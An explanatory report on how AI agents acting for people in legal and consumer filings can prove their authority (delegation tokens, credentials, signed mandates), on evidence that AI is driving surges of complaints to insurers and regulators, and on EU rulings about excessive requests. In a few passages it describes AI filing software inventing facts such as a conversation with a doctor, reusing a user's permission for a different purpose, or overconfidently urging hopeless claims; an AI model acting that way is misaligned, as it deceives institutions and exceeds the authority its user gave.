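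A delegation token of this kind has a `sub` ("subject") field, which identifies Ana, and an `act` ("actor") field, which identifies the software. This is often called the "on behalf of" pattern. Each log entry could then record both names, which would settle the question that could not be settled from the insurer's logs.

The `act` field can also list earlier actors. If Ana's filing service passes her request to a second company, the new token names the second company as the current actor and lists the filing service inside that entry. Under the standard, a recipient deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the current actor; earlier actors are listed for information. South's OpenID paper calls for the recipient to be able to verify every step back to the user, which is closer to the German rule for subagents.

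Developers don't yet use these fields consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because the existing specifications don't define one. Until developers agree on a format, a recipient's system may not check the token field that names the agent.

### Three tokens that refer to each other

The framework that South and colleagues proposed in January 2025 is meant to work with recipients that have never dealt with the agent. It relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes a single character of the signed text, the check fails.

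Ana would first log in to an *OpenID provider*, a service such as Google that confirms people's identity to other websites, and register her software agent there. The company that makes the agent could handle the registration in the background. The framework then uses three tokens:

- The **user ID token** contains information about Ana. The OpenID provider signs it, as it already does when someone uses a Google account to log in to another site.
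- The **agent ID token** identifies the particular agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. The agent's owner controls the keys behind it, and recipients can ask the OpenID provider about the agent. The paper is less definite about who signs this token.
- The **delegation token** states that Ana authorizes this agent, for what, and until when. Ana signs it herself. It includes a fingerprint of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach her permission to a different person or agent.

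A recipient that trusts the OpenID provider checks that the user ID token is valid, that the agent ID token is properly issued, and that the delegation token refers to both. It then compares the request with the permission.

The delegation token can expire on a set date and can contain an address where the recipient can check whether Ana has withdrawn it. An insurer that checked before accepting an appeal would know if Ana had dismissed the agent. But Ana would have to remember to withdraw the permission, even after the insurer had paid her claim, because the token would otherwise look valid until it expired.

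Permission is much harder to withdraw once an agent has passed it on. Some tokens let an agent create a narrower copy for another agent without contacting anyone. South's OpenID paper calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved, because no clear mechanism carries Ana's withdrawal to every copy. It suggests limiting how many times a token can be used, which reduces the damage if a withdrawal arrives late. This suits filings well, since a permission to file one appeal should work only once.

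The weakest point of the three-token design is probably Ana's signature. Few Californians have a key for signing documents. If Ana's software provider creates her key and keeps it on its own servers, the provider can sign anything in her name. The recipient would then have to trust the provider's honesty, much as it does when a filing service sends a scanned signature. The design gives stronger proof if the key stays on Ana's phone and she has to unlock it for each signature.

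### Credentials in a digital wallet

*Verifiable credentials* are an alternative that depends less on a central login service. An issuer, such as a government office, signs a statement about a person. The person keeps it in a wallet app and shows it to a recipient, who checks the issuer's signature. Ana could use one credential to show who she is and sign another that authorizes her agent.

The main advantage is privacy. With *selective disclosure*, Ana can prove one fact without revealing the rest of the credential. For example, she can prove that she lives in California without revealing her address. The issuer also doesn't need to take part each time she uses the credential, whereas in the OpenID design the login provider can see which recipients her agent deals with.

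South and colleagues nonetheless built their main proposal on OpenID, because websites already have well-tested software for renewing tokens, withdrawing them and restricting them to one recipient. Credential systems would have to reproduce all this at scale. They expect a mixture of the two approaches to be most practical, such as an agent ID token with a credential inside it.

EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet can prove who Ana is, but to check what she has allowed her software to do, recipients also need a credential that describes the mandate in terms their systems can process.

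### The Data Rights Protocol

The Data Rights Protocol is a common format for privacy requests, written for authorized agents. Consumer Reports and its partners launched it in October 2021. Fahs and Mahoney had argued that year for standard ways of sending requests, because consumers can't realistically write to hundreds of companies.

In version 0.9 of the specification, a request is a short signed message. It contains:

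- the identity of the agent and of the one business the request is for;
- the time the agent created it and the time it expires, with a recommended maximum of 15 minutes between them;
- the right the consumer wants to use, such as deletion, and the law it comes from;
- the consumer's name and contact details, with a mark beside each detail that the agent has verified.

The business, or a company that handles requests for it, first checks the signature against the agent's public key, listed in a shared directory. It then checks that the agent named in the message is the one that sent it, that the message is meant for this business, and that the current time falls between the two times in the message. These checks stop someone from resending a copied request later or to another company.

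The agent signs the request, and the consumer doesn't have to. The signature therefore proves that an agent such as Permission Slip sent the request and vouches for the consumer's identity, but not that the consumer agreed. The message can refer to a power of attorney that the consumer signed, but this is optional, and version 0.9 left the details for later. A dishonest agent in the directory could send valid requests for people who had never heard of it, as the lead generators did with the net neutrality comments.

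The protocol controls who can join its network. Members must accept common rules, and each agent must publish how it verifies consumers. According to the specification, agents are trusted this far for a practical reason, because a consumer who wants her data from 50 companies shouldn't have to prove her identity 50 times. This arrangement works much like the implied warranty of authority in agency law, and the signature makes it easy to prove who made the promise. Its value still depends on whether anyone checks the agents and removes bad ones.

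The protocol would also fix some ordinary failures that Consumer Reports encountered. Every request gets its own number, so the agent can tell which consumer a status update concerns. A refusal comes with a reason, such as suspected fraud or no matching record. The agent must also give the consumer a way to cancel an open request.

Adoption has been slow. Consumer Reports (2025) announced version 1.0 of the protocol in January 2025, and said that the privacy companies OneTrust, Transcend and Yorba had built it into their systems, as had Permission Slip. Later that year, Consumer Reports reported a successful test on live systems, in which Permission Slip sent requests to Consumer Reports' own privacy department, which uses OneTrust. The test showed that the software works, but not that an unrelated business would accept the requests. At that point, the members had yet to adopt an agreement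 on how to govern the network. In April 2026, Consumer Reports was still complaining to California's privacy agency about businesses that refuse to communicate with agents, so the protocol had evidently not solved that problem.

### A public register of mandates

A government can also keep the record of who may act for whom, as the Netherlands does with DigiD Machtigen. DigiD is the login that Dutch residents use for public services, and *machtigen* means "to authorize". A person can authorize a relative or friend to use a particular service on their behalf, such as filing an income tax return. The helper then logs in with their own DigiD and states whom they are acting for, and the register shows whether they have a current mandate for that service. The person who gave the mandate can withdraw it.

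The helper can also start the process by requesting a mandate. The register then sends a code by post to the principal's official address. If the principal agrees, she gives the code to the helper, who uses it to activate the mandate. The address comes from the government's records, so the helper can't supply a false one. The process also works for a principal who never uses the internet. A dishonest helper who lives at the same address could still intercept the letter or pressure her into handing over the code.

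The register is a useful model for software agents but not a ready solution. A DigiD belongs to a person, so a program can't be registered as the helper. If the helper lets software use their login, the public agency again sees a person when a program is acting. The mandate also covers a service rather than a particular filing, so it can show that Luis may handle Ana's taxes but not that she approved the figures he submitted.

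### Signed approvals for a single act

Payment companies have worked on the narrower problem of proving that a buyer agreed to a particular purchase, which her general permission to shop doesn't prove. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two signed records called mandates. An *intent mandate* records the user's instruction, such as a request to buy concert tickets below a certain price. A *cart mandate* records approval of the exact purchase. The user normally signs the cart mandate, but the agent can create it for her if the purchase precisely meets the conditions in the intent mandate.

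*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design, the Authority Protocol, which the company ChainIT developed for payments. The protocol records the authority a person or organization grants an agent, with limits on purpose, amount and time. The agent can act alone within those limits, but a person with authority must approve any payment that goes to a new recipient or exceeds the amount. The system calculates a fingerprint of the transaction's details and ties the approval to it, so changing the amount or destination invalidates the approval. After approval, the agent gets a single-use credential. The paper is ChainIT's account of its own product and does not test how well the design works.

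The same method would suit Ana's appeal. Her software could show her the final letter, calculate its fingerprint, and ask her to sign the fingerprint. If the software later changed a sentence, the insurer would see that her signature no longer matched the letter. For the 200 opt-outs, something like an intent mandate would be enough.

### Unfinished standards

Standards bodies are working on all this but haven't agreed on a general method. South's OpenID paper found that existing tools work well when one organization controls both the agent and the systems it uses, but less well when an agent moves between organizations, as Ana's software does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap in two widely used protocols, one for connecting AI models to tools and another for connecting agents to each other. Both have standard ways to check systems' identities,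 but they describe permissions only in broad terms.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has received several proposals. One of its working groups adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) and is developing it under a new name. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including one for evidence that the user consented. Such evidence would be particularly useful for filings, but the draft is an individual proposal, which anyone may submit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to AI agents and asked for comments.

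None of this work is mainly about legal filings. An insurer that wanted to accept delegation tokens today would have to choose a format and hope that Ana's software used the same one.

### A token for Ana's access request

Suppose the insurer and Ana's software had agreed on a format. Ana wants a copy of the insurer's file on one claim, and an invented company, Example Filing, runs her software. The token below follows the design by South and colleagues and uses field names from existing standards where they fit. The fields `user_ref`, `agent_ref`, `limits` and `status` are invented for this example.

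| Field | Value | What the insurer checks |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | Ana's account at her login service | The signature fits the public key listed for this account |
| `sub` (subject) | The same account | The account belongs to one of its policyholders |
| `user_ref` | Fingerprint of Ana's user ID token | The attached ID token has this fingerprint, and the login service signed it |
| `act` (actor) | Assistant 58, run by Example Filing | The sender can prove that it has this assistant's private key |
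| `agent_ref` | Fingerprint of the agent ID token | The attached token has this fingerprint, and the login service knows the assistant |
| `aud` (audience) | The insurer | The token is meant for this insurer |
| `scope` | Copy of file | The request doesn't ask for anything else, such as a deletion |
| `limits` | Claim 4471 only; send the file to Ana's online account | The request concerns this claim and names this destination |
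| `nbf` (not before) | January 11, 2027, 9:00 a.m. | This time has passed |
| `exp` (expires) | January 18, 2027, 9:00 a.m. | This time hasn't passed |
| `jti` (token number) | 9c41e7, valid once | The insurer hasn't already accepted this number |
| `status` | An address at the login service | Ana hasn't withdrawn the token |

A computer can do most of these checks in well under a second, and they would stop several kinds of misuse. If the software sends the token to a different insurer, the `aud` check fails. If someone changes "copy of file" to "delete file", Ana's signature no longer matches. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the assistant's private key.

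The `sub` line is harder to use than it looks, because the insurer has to match Ana's login account to one of its customers. An email address that the login service has verified and the insurer has on file is a good start. For a file of medical records, the insurer may reasonably want more, such as a login to her existing insurance account, so Ana may have to link the two accounts herself the first time.

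The `limits` line needs a shared vocabulary. A computer can compare claim numbers, but an instruction like "only what I need for the appeal" is too vague for it to check. Turning Ana's wishes into precise limits is a separate problem, and software can get it wrong before anyone signs.

The insurer also can't enforce some limits. Ana might have told her software not to disclose her date of birth. She could put that instruction in the token, but by the time the insurer read it, the software might already have sent her date of birth in the same message.

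If Example Filing is acting as Ana's agent, the token should name the company as well as the assistant. If the request were made to a supermarket under California's privacy act, such a token might count as Ana's signed permission, though the supermarket could still confirm it with her.

### What a valid token doesn't prove

A valid token proves that somebody used Ana's key to approve the listed terms, but not that Ana understood them. A "free compensation checker" could ask her to unlock her phone and tap "continue", and so get a valid signature on a contract she never read. Better technology could make that contract harder for her to dispute, because the firm could produce strong evidence that she agreed. Clear wording on the approval screen is therefore at least as important as the cryptography.

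The token also doesn't show that the facts in a filing are true. Ana's signature on the fingerprint of an appeal proves that the text hasn't changed since she approved it, but she could have approved it without noticing that the software had invented a conversation with her doctor.

The agent can also stay within its permission and still do something Ana wouldn't have wanted. A token that allows one appeal before the end of January also allows a weak appeal on January 11, a week before her doctor's letter arrives. Zhou and Zhang warn that finishing a task doesn't show that the agent stayed within the user's authority. For example, it might obtain Ana's file with a permission she had given it for something else. A recipient checks only the request it receives, so Ana would need a record of everything the agent did.

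For these reasons, a token should change the dispute rather than end it. Ana could no longer easily claim that a stranger had sent the request, but she should still be able to argue that the provider misled her about what she was signing or that its software chose badly.

### Privacy and people without a digital identity

Strong identification creates a record of how people use their rights. If the insurer asks Ana's login service whether her token is still valid, the service learns that she is dealing with that insurer. Over time, it could learn that she has requested her medical file, complained about her employer and opted out of tracking at 200 companies. South and colleagues warn that login providers could use such records to build profiles.

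A login service can reduce tracking by giving each recipient a different identifier for Ana, so that two companies can't easily combine their records. Jones and colleagues allow tokens that name only a pseudonym. Credentials with selective disclosure go further by letting the holder reveal only some of their contents, and very short expiry times reduce the need to check whether a token is still valid. South's OpenID paper still describes a conflict, because the traceable records that make an agent accountable also make tracking possible.

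The simplest protection is not to ask for identification when the filing doesn't need it. An opt-out signal, for example, works without anyone knowing who Ana is. A rule that every software agent must carry proof of its user's identity would remove this protection. It might also discourage people from making complaints that they can now make anonymously.

Tokens also exclude people who can't get or use a digital identity. They may lack a smartphone or the documents that a login service requires, or have a disability that prevents them from using a verification app. These people may have the most to gain from help with a filing. If recipients accepted only tokens, a person who can't use one could neither act through an agent nor exercise the right herself. The EU's wallet law guards against this by making the wallets voluntary and forbidding services to disadvantage people who don't use them.

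Recipients should therefore handle requests with a token faster but still accept other proof of authority. An insurer could answer a request that carries a valid token within a day, and one that comes with a signed letter within the normal deadline. It could also use the Dutch method of posting a code to the address it already has for the customer, which takes a few days but needs no app.

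## Is AI increasing the number of filings?

AI is probably increasing the number of filings, but nobody has measured by how much. Many agencies received far more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, and their staff often blame chatbots. The evidence that AI makes filings longer is stronger, because staff can see it in the text.

### When a claim becomes worth filing

A simple economic model predicts that cheap software will lead to more filings. In this model, a person files when the chance of success multiplied by the benefit is greater than the burden of filing, which includes any fee, the time needed to learn the rules and write the letter, and the stress of dealing with the institution.

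Suppose an appeal to a health insurer costs a patient $80 worth of time and effort, and software cuts this to $1. Here are five invented appeals:

| Appeal | Chance of success | Benefit | Chance × benefit | Worth filing at $80? | Worth filing at $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery the plan should have covered | 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Blood test the plan should have covered | 70% | $60 | $42 | No | Yes |
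| Treatment the plan excludes | 2% | $3,000 | $60 | No | Yes |
| Treatment justified with invented symptoms | 5% | $400 | $20 | No | Yes |
| Repeat of an appeal the patient already lost | 0.1% | $500 | $0.50 | No | No |

If 100 patients could file each of these appeals, the insurer would receive 100 appeals at the old cost and 400 at the new one. Successful appeals would rise from 50 to 127, and 70 of those would come from patients whose valid claims used to be too small to pursue. But the insurer would also read and reject 273 appeals instead of 50. The success rate would fall from 50% to about 32%, even though more patients would get what the plan owed them. A falling success rate alone therefore doesn't show that AI has made things worse.

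The model doesn't account for people misjudging their chance of winning. An overconfident chatbot can persuade someone to file a hopeless claim. The model also leaves out that a chatbot can tell people about a right or an office they had never heard of. And the cost doesn't always fall to $1, because if Ana has to declare that the facts in her appeal are true, she still has to read it carefully.

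Few people calculate like this, but Schmitz and colleagues note that the model often describes whole populations well. They cite a study of Boston, where reports of local problems rose by 33% after the city introduced an app for submitting them.

### Appeals that patients don't make

The number of health insurance appeals in the United States could grow a lot. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance. In 2024, the insurers selling these plans denied about 85 million claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, or about 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of those denials, so about a third of the appeals succeeded.

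At that success rate, an appeal that costs $80 is worth filing only if the claim is worth more than about $235, but if the appeal costs $1, a $3 claim is enough. Some people also don't appeal because they don't know they can, which they could learn from a chatbot in seconds. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

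Patients who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so we can't conclude that a third of the 85 million denials were wrong. Many denials also aren't worth appealing. About a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and sometimes a doctor files a new claim and gets paid. Even so, if patients appealed just 3% of denials, insurers would receive about ten times as many appeals as they do now.

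Insurers also refuse some treatments in advance, and patients or their doctors can appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers standard requests to the largest insurers in 2025. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public program that mainly serves older Americans. They reversed 47% in Medicaid plans, which serve people with low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans.

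AI had not produced a surge in appeals of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials by 2024. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, the share of denials that patients or doctors appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then was 11.5% in 2024. This is some evidence that AI did not quickly increase appeals, since appeals usually succeed and chatbots had been widely available for two years. However, the figures end before 2025, when complaints in Europe rose most sharply.

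### Eighty-four surges that people attribute to AI

The broadest evidence comes from a dataset that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They define *agentic flooding* as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, so the definition includes requests from people who paste a chatbot's letter into a form.

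They had an AI model search the web for possible cases in 12 countries, across the same 13 areas of government in each, such as tax, benefits and courts. The model named 2,288 candidate services. A service entered the dataset only if it met three criteria:

- AI could plausibly make it cheaper to file there, for example by writing a complaint that a person can submit online.
- An official statement or another good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fits this explanation.
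- The agency itself, or a reputable outside source, attributed the change to the public's use of AI.

The AI model drafted and reviewed the entries, and a researcher checked each case before including it. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 of them, more than any other area. In 87% of the cases, the surge came from AI's ability to write legally sophisticated text cheaply. Requests became more numerous in 60% of the cases, longer or more complex in 90%, and both in half.

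The more serious cases fit the economic model. They include lawsuits over benefits in Germany, civil claims in the United Kingdom and South Korea, and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands. In each, a successful filing is worth money or forces the authorities to act, and difficult paperwork used to stop many people from filing.

Schmitz and colleagues say their method can't show that AI caused the surges or how common they are. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures for volume over time, and some of those figures began rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The cases also came from a non-random set of 2,288 services, because the AI model was looking for services that might have a surge.

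The researchers argue that any other explanation would require many agencies in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. This argument is reasonable but weaker than it seems, because agencies read the same news about AI, and a busy agency may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own delays. The researchers also included only surges that someone had attributed to AI, so the agreement among these cases partly reflects how they were chosen. But the same rule probably excluded some surges that AI did cause without officials noticing.

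### What agencies' own counts show

Several European bodies have published counts that separate the filings they received from those that moved to a further stage. Ireland's Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* gives the total number of new cases, and the law firm Matheson's summary, *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025* (2026), gives the number that entered formal complaint handling. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, published similar figures. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor EDPS reports a sharp increase in complaints* covers the office that checks how those institutions handle personal data.

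| Body | Filings in 2024 | Filings in 2025 | Filings that went further in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Data Protection Commission | 11,091 | 16,160 (up 45%) | 3,385 entered complaint handling (up 27%) |
| European Ombudsman | 2,264 | 3,490 (up 54%) | 492 inquiries (up 19%) |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 555 | 2,725 (up 391%) | 133 admissible complaints (up 23%) |

At all three bodies, total filings grew much faster than the filings that went further. The difference is greatest at the European Data Protection Supervisor, where only about 25 of the 2,170 additional complaints were admissible. Most of the office's complaints concerned matters outside its remit. At the European Ombudsman, the number of inquiries probably understates how many of the new complaints were relevant, because the office doesn't open an inquiry into every complaint it could consider. Complaints within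 its mandate rose by 42%, according to its report for 2025.

The Irish total includes queries as well as complaints, and it is still growing. The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reports that the commission expects more than 20,000 cases in 2026. Its staff can often tell when someone has used a chatbot, because people paste in the whole exchange, including their own question. One of the most common issues was that a company had not answered a request for personal data. If software also helps people make more of those requests, it may indirectly increase complaints to the commission.

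German regulators report similar rises. Berlin's office received 8,436 submissions from January to November 2025, about 50% more than in 2024, according to heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority*. More than two-thirds were requests for advice rather than formal complaints. Complaints rose by 58% to 6,070 in Hesse and by more than 90% to 7,673 in Baden-Württemberg, according to heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*.

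Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and public insurance, had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024. These courts largely blame AI-written claims for the increase, according to Schmitz and colleagues, who cite the legal news site LTO. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum used freedom of information requests to get three years of monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies in the United Kingdom. He found a broad rise in complaints, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analyzed AI's role in it. British public servants have since reported receiving both more complaints and longer ones, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, published in November 2026.

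### The largest rise has other causes too

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards consumers' complaints to financial companies and asks them to respond. It received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
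| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 100% |

Complaints rose fourfold from 2023 to 2025 and almost sevenfold from 2021 to 2025, so any claim of a "fivefold" rise needs a starting year. The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. Complaints nearly tripled in the two years before 2022, when chatbots could not have been responsible, and grew most slowly in the period when ChatGPT appeared. They then doubled in both 2024 and 2025, which fits AI better.

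The rise is also concentrated in one subject. About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports and similar records. These complaints have grown more than 37-fold since 2019, while all others have grown about fourfold. A chatbot can write a complaint about a bank account as easily as one about a credit report, so the ease of writing complaints with AI doesn't explain the difference alone.

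The CFPB lists several causes besides AI. Credit repair companies, which charge people to improve their credit records, use the complaint process as part of their business. Social media influencers encourage followers to complain, and newer companies try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. The complaint form also lets one person complain about up to four companies at once, so someone who finds the same error at all three national credit bureaus can add three complaints to the total.

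Many complaints also seem to come from templates, which don't require AI. Frank on Fraud's blog post *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* estimates, from an AI-assisted analysis, that 43% of published complaint texts were copied from templates. The post is a weak source for an exact figure, but its finding fits the CFPB's account of credit repair companies.

The variation between states also suggests that access to chatbots isn't the only factor. Georgia had about 22 times as many complaints per person as Vermont in 2025, although people in both states can use the same ones. Differences in people's finances may explain some of the gap, but local credit repair businesses or word of mouth may matter too.

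The CFPB's annual report says that AI helps "bad actors" flood the system, but it doesn't say how many complaints involved AI. Rosenbaum mentions an American study that found signs of AI-written text in 18% of complaints to the bureau. Even if nobody would have filed those complaints without AI, they would have raised the total by only about 22%. The study appeared in early 2025, so the share may have been much higher by the end of that year.

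### How much of the rise comes from AI?

Signs of AI in a complaint show that the person used it, but that person might have complained without it. Someone who would have written two paragraphs may now send ten pages. This gives the regulator more work without increasing the number of complaints, and probably explains why longer or more complex filings are so common in the dataset.

Misdirected complaints are better evidence that AI creates new filings. Before chatbots, few people with a grievance against a private company would have thought of complaining to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which can't help them. The Ombudsman attributes part of its rise in filings to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help with the EU administration. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, also says chatbots have made her office more visible. People who found these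 offices through AI might not otherwise have filed.

Publicity may also have contributed to the rise. The Ombudsman ran information campaigns in 2025 for its 30th anniversary, and the Irish commission ran an advertising campaign about parents who post pictures of their children online. Neither campaign alone seems likely to explain a rise of about half.

In some places people also had more to complain about. In Hesse, complaints about credit bureaus rose from 503 to 1,613, which accounts for about half of the state's total increase. Cases about video surveillance rose by about 80% in both Hesse and Baden-Württemberg, possibly because cameras got cheaper. AI could still have helped people write these complaints, but if it helped equally with every subject, it can't explain why credit bureaus stand out.

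AI is probably a major cause of the rise in filings at European offices. The increases happened at about the same time in offices with different tasks, and staff in several of them recognize chatbot text in the filings. AI's share of the much larger rise in complaints to the CFPB is less clear, because credit repair companies were already driving up complaints before chatbots were common.

### Valid claims and weak ones

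Agencies' counts suggest that AI brings in both valid claims that people would not have made before and claims that should never have been filed. Admissible complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor rose by 23%, a real increase in people using a right, but the office had to sort through nearly five times as many complaints as before to find them.

Someone who complains to the European Ombudsman about a national agency has chosen the wrong body but may still have a strong case. According to *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* in The Brussels Times, the Ombudsman refers complaints about how a member state applies EU law to that country's ombudsman. Counting such complaints as failures would understate how many people had a genuine grievance.

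Other filings are weak or partly invented. Kamp says AI's assessments of the law are often incomplete or wrong, and that her office has received complaints citing court rulings that don't exist. The grievance behind such a complaint may still be real, but staff have to look for the ruling before they can dismiss it. Deliberate fraud seems less common in the government dataset, where most cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith. Exceptions include attempts in Brazil to claim disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

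More complaints to the CFPB appeared to succeed, but the success rate probably fell, as in the invented insurance example. The three national credit bureaus reported granting non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in more than 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. That number grew by about 60%, while credit-reporting complaints roughly doubled. These figures don't reliably measure how many claims were valid, because the companies defined relief differently and may have deleted accurate information after a complaint.

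Companies and consumer advocates interpret the same complaints differently. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected fraud, but one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these. That bureau probably applies a much looser test for fraud than the others, though it may instead attract nearly all the fraud. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* argues that people often complain because their credit reports contain real errors, and that the CFPB is making those errors harder to report.

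There is even less evidence on whether AI improves a person's chance of winning. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign of this in the German social courts, where people challenge costly denials more often than before. Rosenbaum suggests that AI may particularly help people who are less proficient in English, but his complaint figures don't include outcomes. None of these sources compares the results of similar claims with and without AI.

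An agency could start to fill this gap by asking on its form whether the person used AI, then comparing outcomes for similar complaints made with and without it. Some people would lie, and those who use AI may differ from those who don't. But even a rough comparison would help the agency tell whether it needs more staff to decide valid claims or better directions to keep people from writing to the wrong office.

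## When can an institution refuse mass or repeated requests?

An institution can usually refuse a request only because of something the requester did, such as abusing the right or asking again for what they already have. A large number of requests is rarely enough. The main exception is the United Kingdom's freedom-of-information law, which sometimes lets a public authority refuse requests from different people because of their combined cost.

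### Seventy-seven complaints in Austria

Under the GDPR, using a privacy right and complaining to a regulator are both normally free. But if requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because of their repetitive character", the recipient may charge a reasonable fee based on its administrative costs, or refuse to act. The recipient has to prove that they are. Article 12(5) sets this rule for organizations that hold personal data, and Article 57(4) sets nearly the same rule for regulators.

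The GDPR doesn't define "excessive", and an Austrian dispute tested whether a high number of complaints is enough to qualify. In February 2020 a man identified in court papers as F R complained to Austria's data protection authority that a company had not answered his access request within a month. The authority refused to act. F R had sent it 77 similar complaints about different companies in about 20 months, and he regularly phoned with more facts and requests. A court annulled the refusal, the authority appealed, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the question to the EU's highest court.

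In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that Article 57(4) covers complaints, but held that a regulator can't call them excessive because of their number alone. Its main reason was that a person may complain often because many companies have ignored their requests. Someone ignored by 77 companies has 77 valid complaints, and a fixed limit would stop the people with the most valid complaints from pursuing all of them.

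The judges also rejected the argument that one person's complaints take staff away from everyone else's. EU countries have to give their regulators enough funding to process all the complaints they receive, and increase it if people complain more. A regulator therefore can't refuse extra complaints for lack of staff, even if it blames chatbots for the surge.

The regulator has to show from the circumstances that the person intended abuse. It may infer this if the complaints were not objectively necessary to protect the person's rights. The judges gave the example of someone who complains about many companies they may have no connection with, where the content of the complaints and other facts suggest they aim to paralyze the regulator. Once it has proved abuse, the regulator can choose between charging a fee and refusing to act. It must give reasons, and its choice must be proportionate,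 but it doesn't always have to try a fee first.

The judges left it to the Austrian courts to decide whether F R had abused his right. There were other disputes like his. According to Schoenherr's *Austria* (2025), the Supreme Administrative Court ruled on excessive or unfounded requests to regulators in six cases in one day that January.

A test based on intention is awkward to apply to software. Suppose a woman tells a software agent to request her data from 300 companies and complain about each one that misses the deadline. If the companies hold her data and ignored her, all the complaints are legitimate, even if there are far more than 77. If the software picked the companies from a business directory, the complaints look like the judges' example of abuse, but she may not know how it chose them. A fault could also make the software send one complaint 500 times without anyone intending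 it. The regulator could presumably treat the copies as one complaint and answer it once, which would not be a refusal.

### When a first request is abusive

The second case involved a single request. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany, and asked for a copy of his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters as evidence that he routinely subscribed to companies' newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

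The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (March 19, 2026) explains that even a first request can be excessive. The company has to show that the person made the request to create an artificial claim for compensation, not to find out how it used the data and whether this was lawful. Relevant facts include whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved. Public information that the person has made many such requests, each followed by a claim for compensation, can count as evidence.

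The judges also made such claims less profitable. A person can receive compensation for a wrongly refused request, including for uncertainty about what happened to their data. But they must prove they suffered damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was the main cause of that damage.

The Arnsberg court still has to decide whether this request was abusive. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* quotes a barrister's summary that companies may rely on the exception only in exceptional circumstances. The two judgments are consistent because a high number of requests is only evidence of what the person intended, so 77 complaints may be legitimate and a single request may be abusive.

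### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would make refusals easier by amending Article 12(5). According to the law firm Reed Smith, a company could refuse an access request from someone who abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The amendment would also treat overly broad requests as excessive and make it easier for companies to prove excessiveness. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, a company would only need reasonable grounds to believe that the person is abusing the right.

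The wording about purposes is the most contentious part, because people often request their data for reasons other than data protection. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his medical records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist. If Ana lived in Germany and requested her insurance file to prepare an appeal, the Commission's wording would let the insurer argue that she wanted money rather than data protection.

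Companies do have reason to complain, though. Freshfields, a law firm that advises them, says that the same people sometimes send several requests within a short time, often to prepare for litigation, and that companies find these hard to reject. The Commission argues that the standard of proof should be lower because the evidence of abuse is mostly outside the company's control. A small optician can't easily prove what a stranger intended, and Brillen Rottler could try only because other people had written about the man.

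EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would let companies refuse, delay or charge for requests by claiming abuse. Workers could lose a useful source of evidence. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that criticizes the proposal. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intention.

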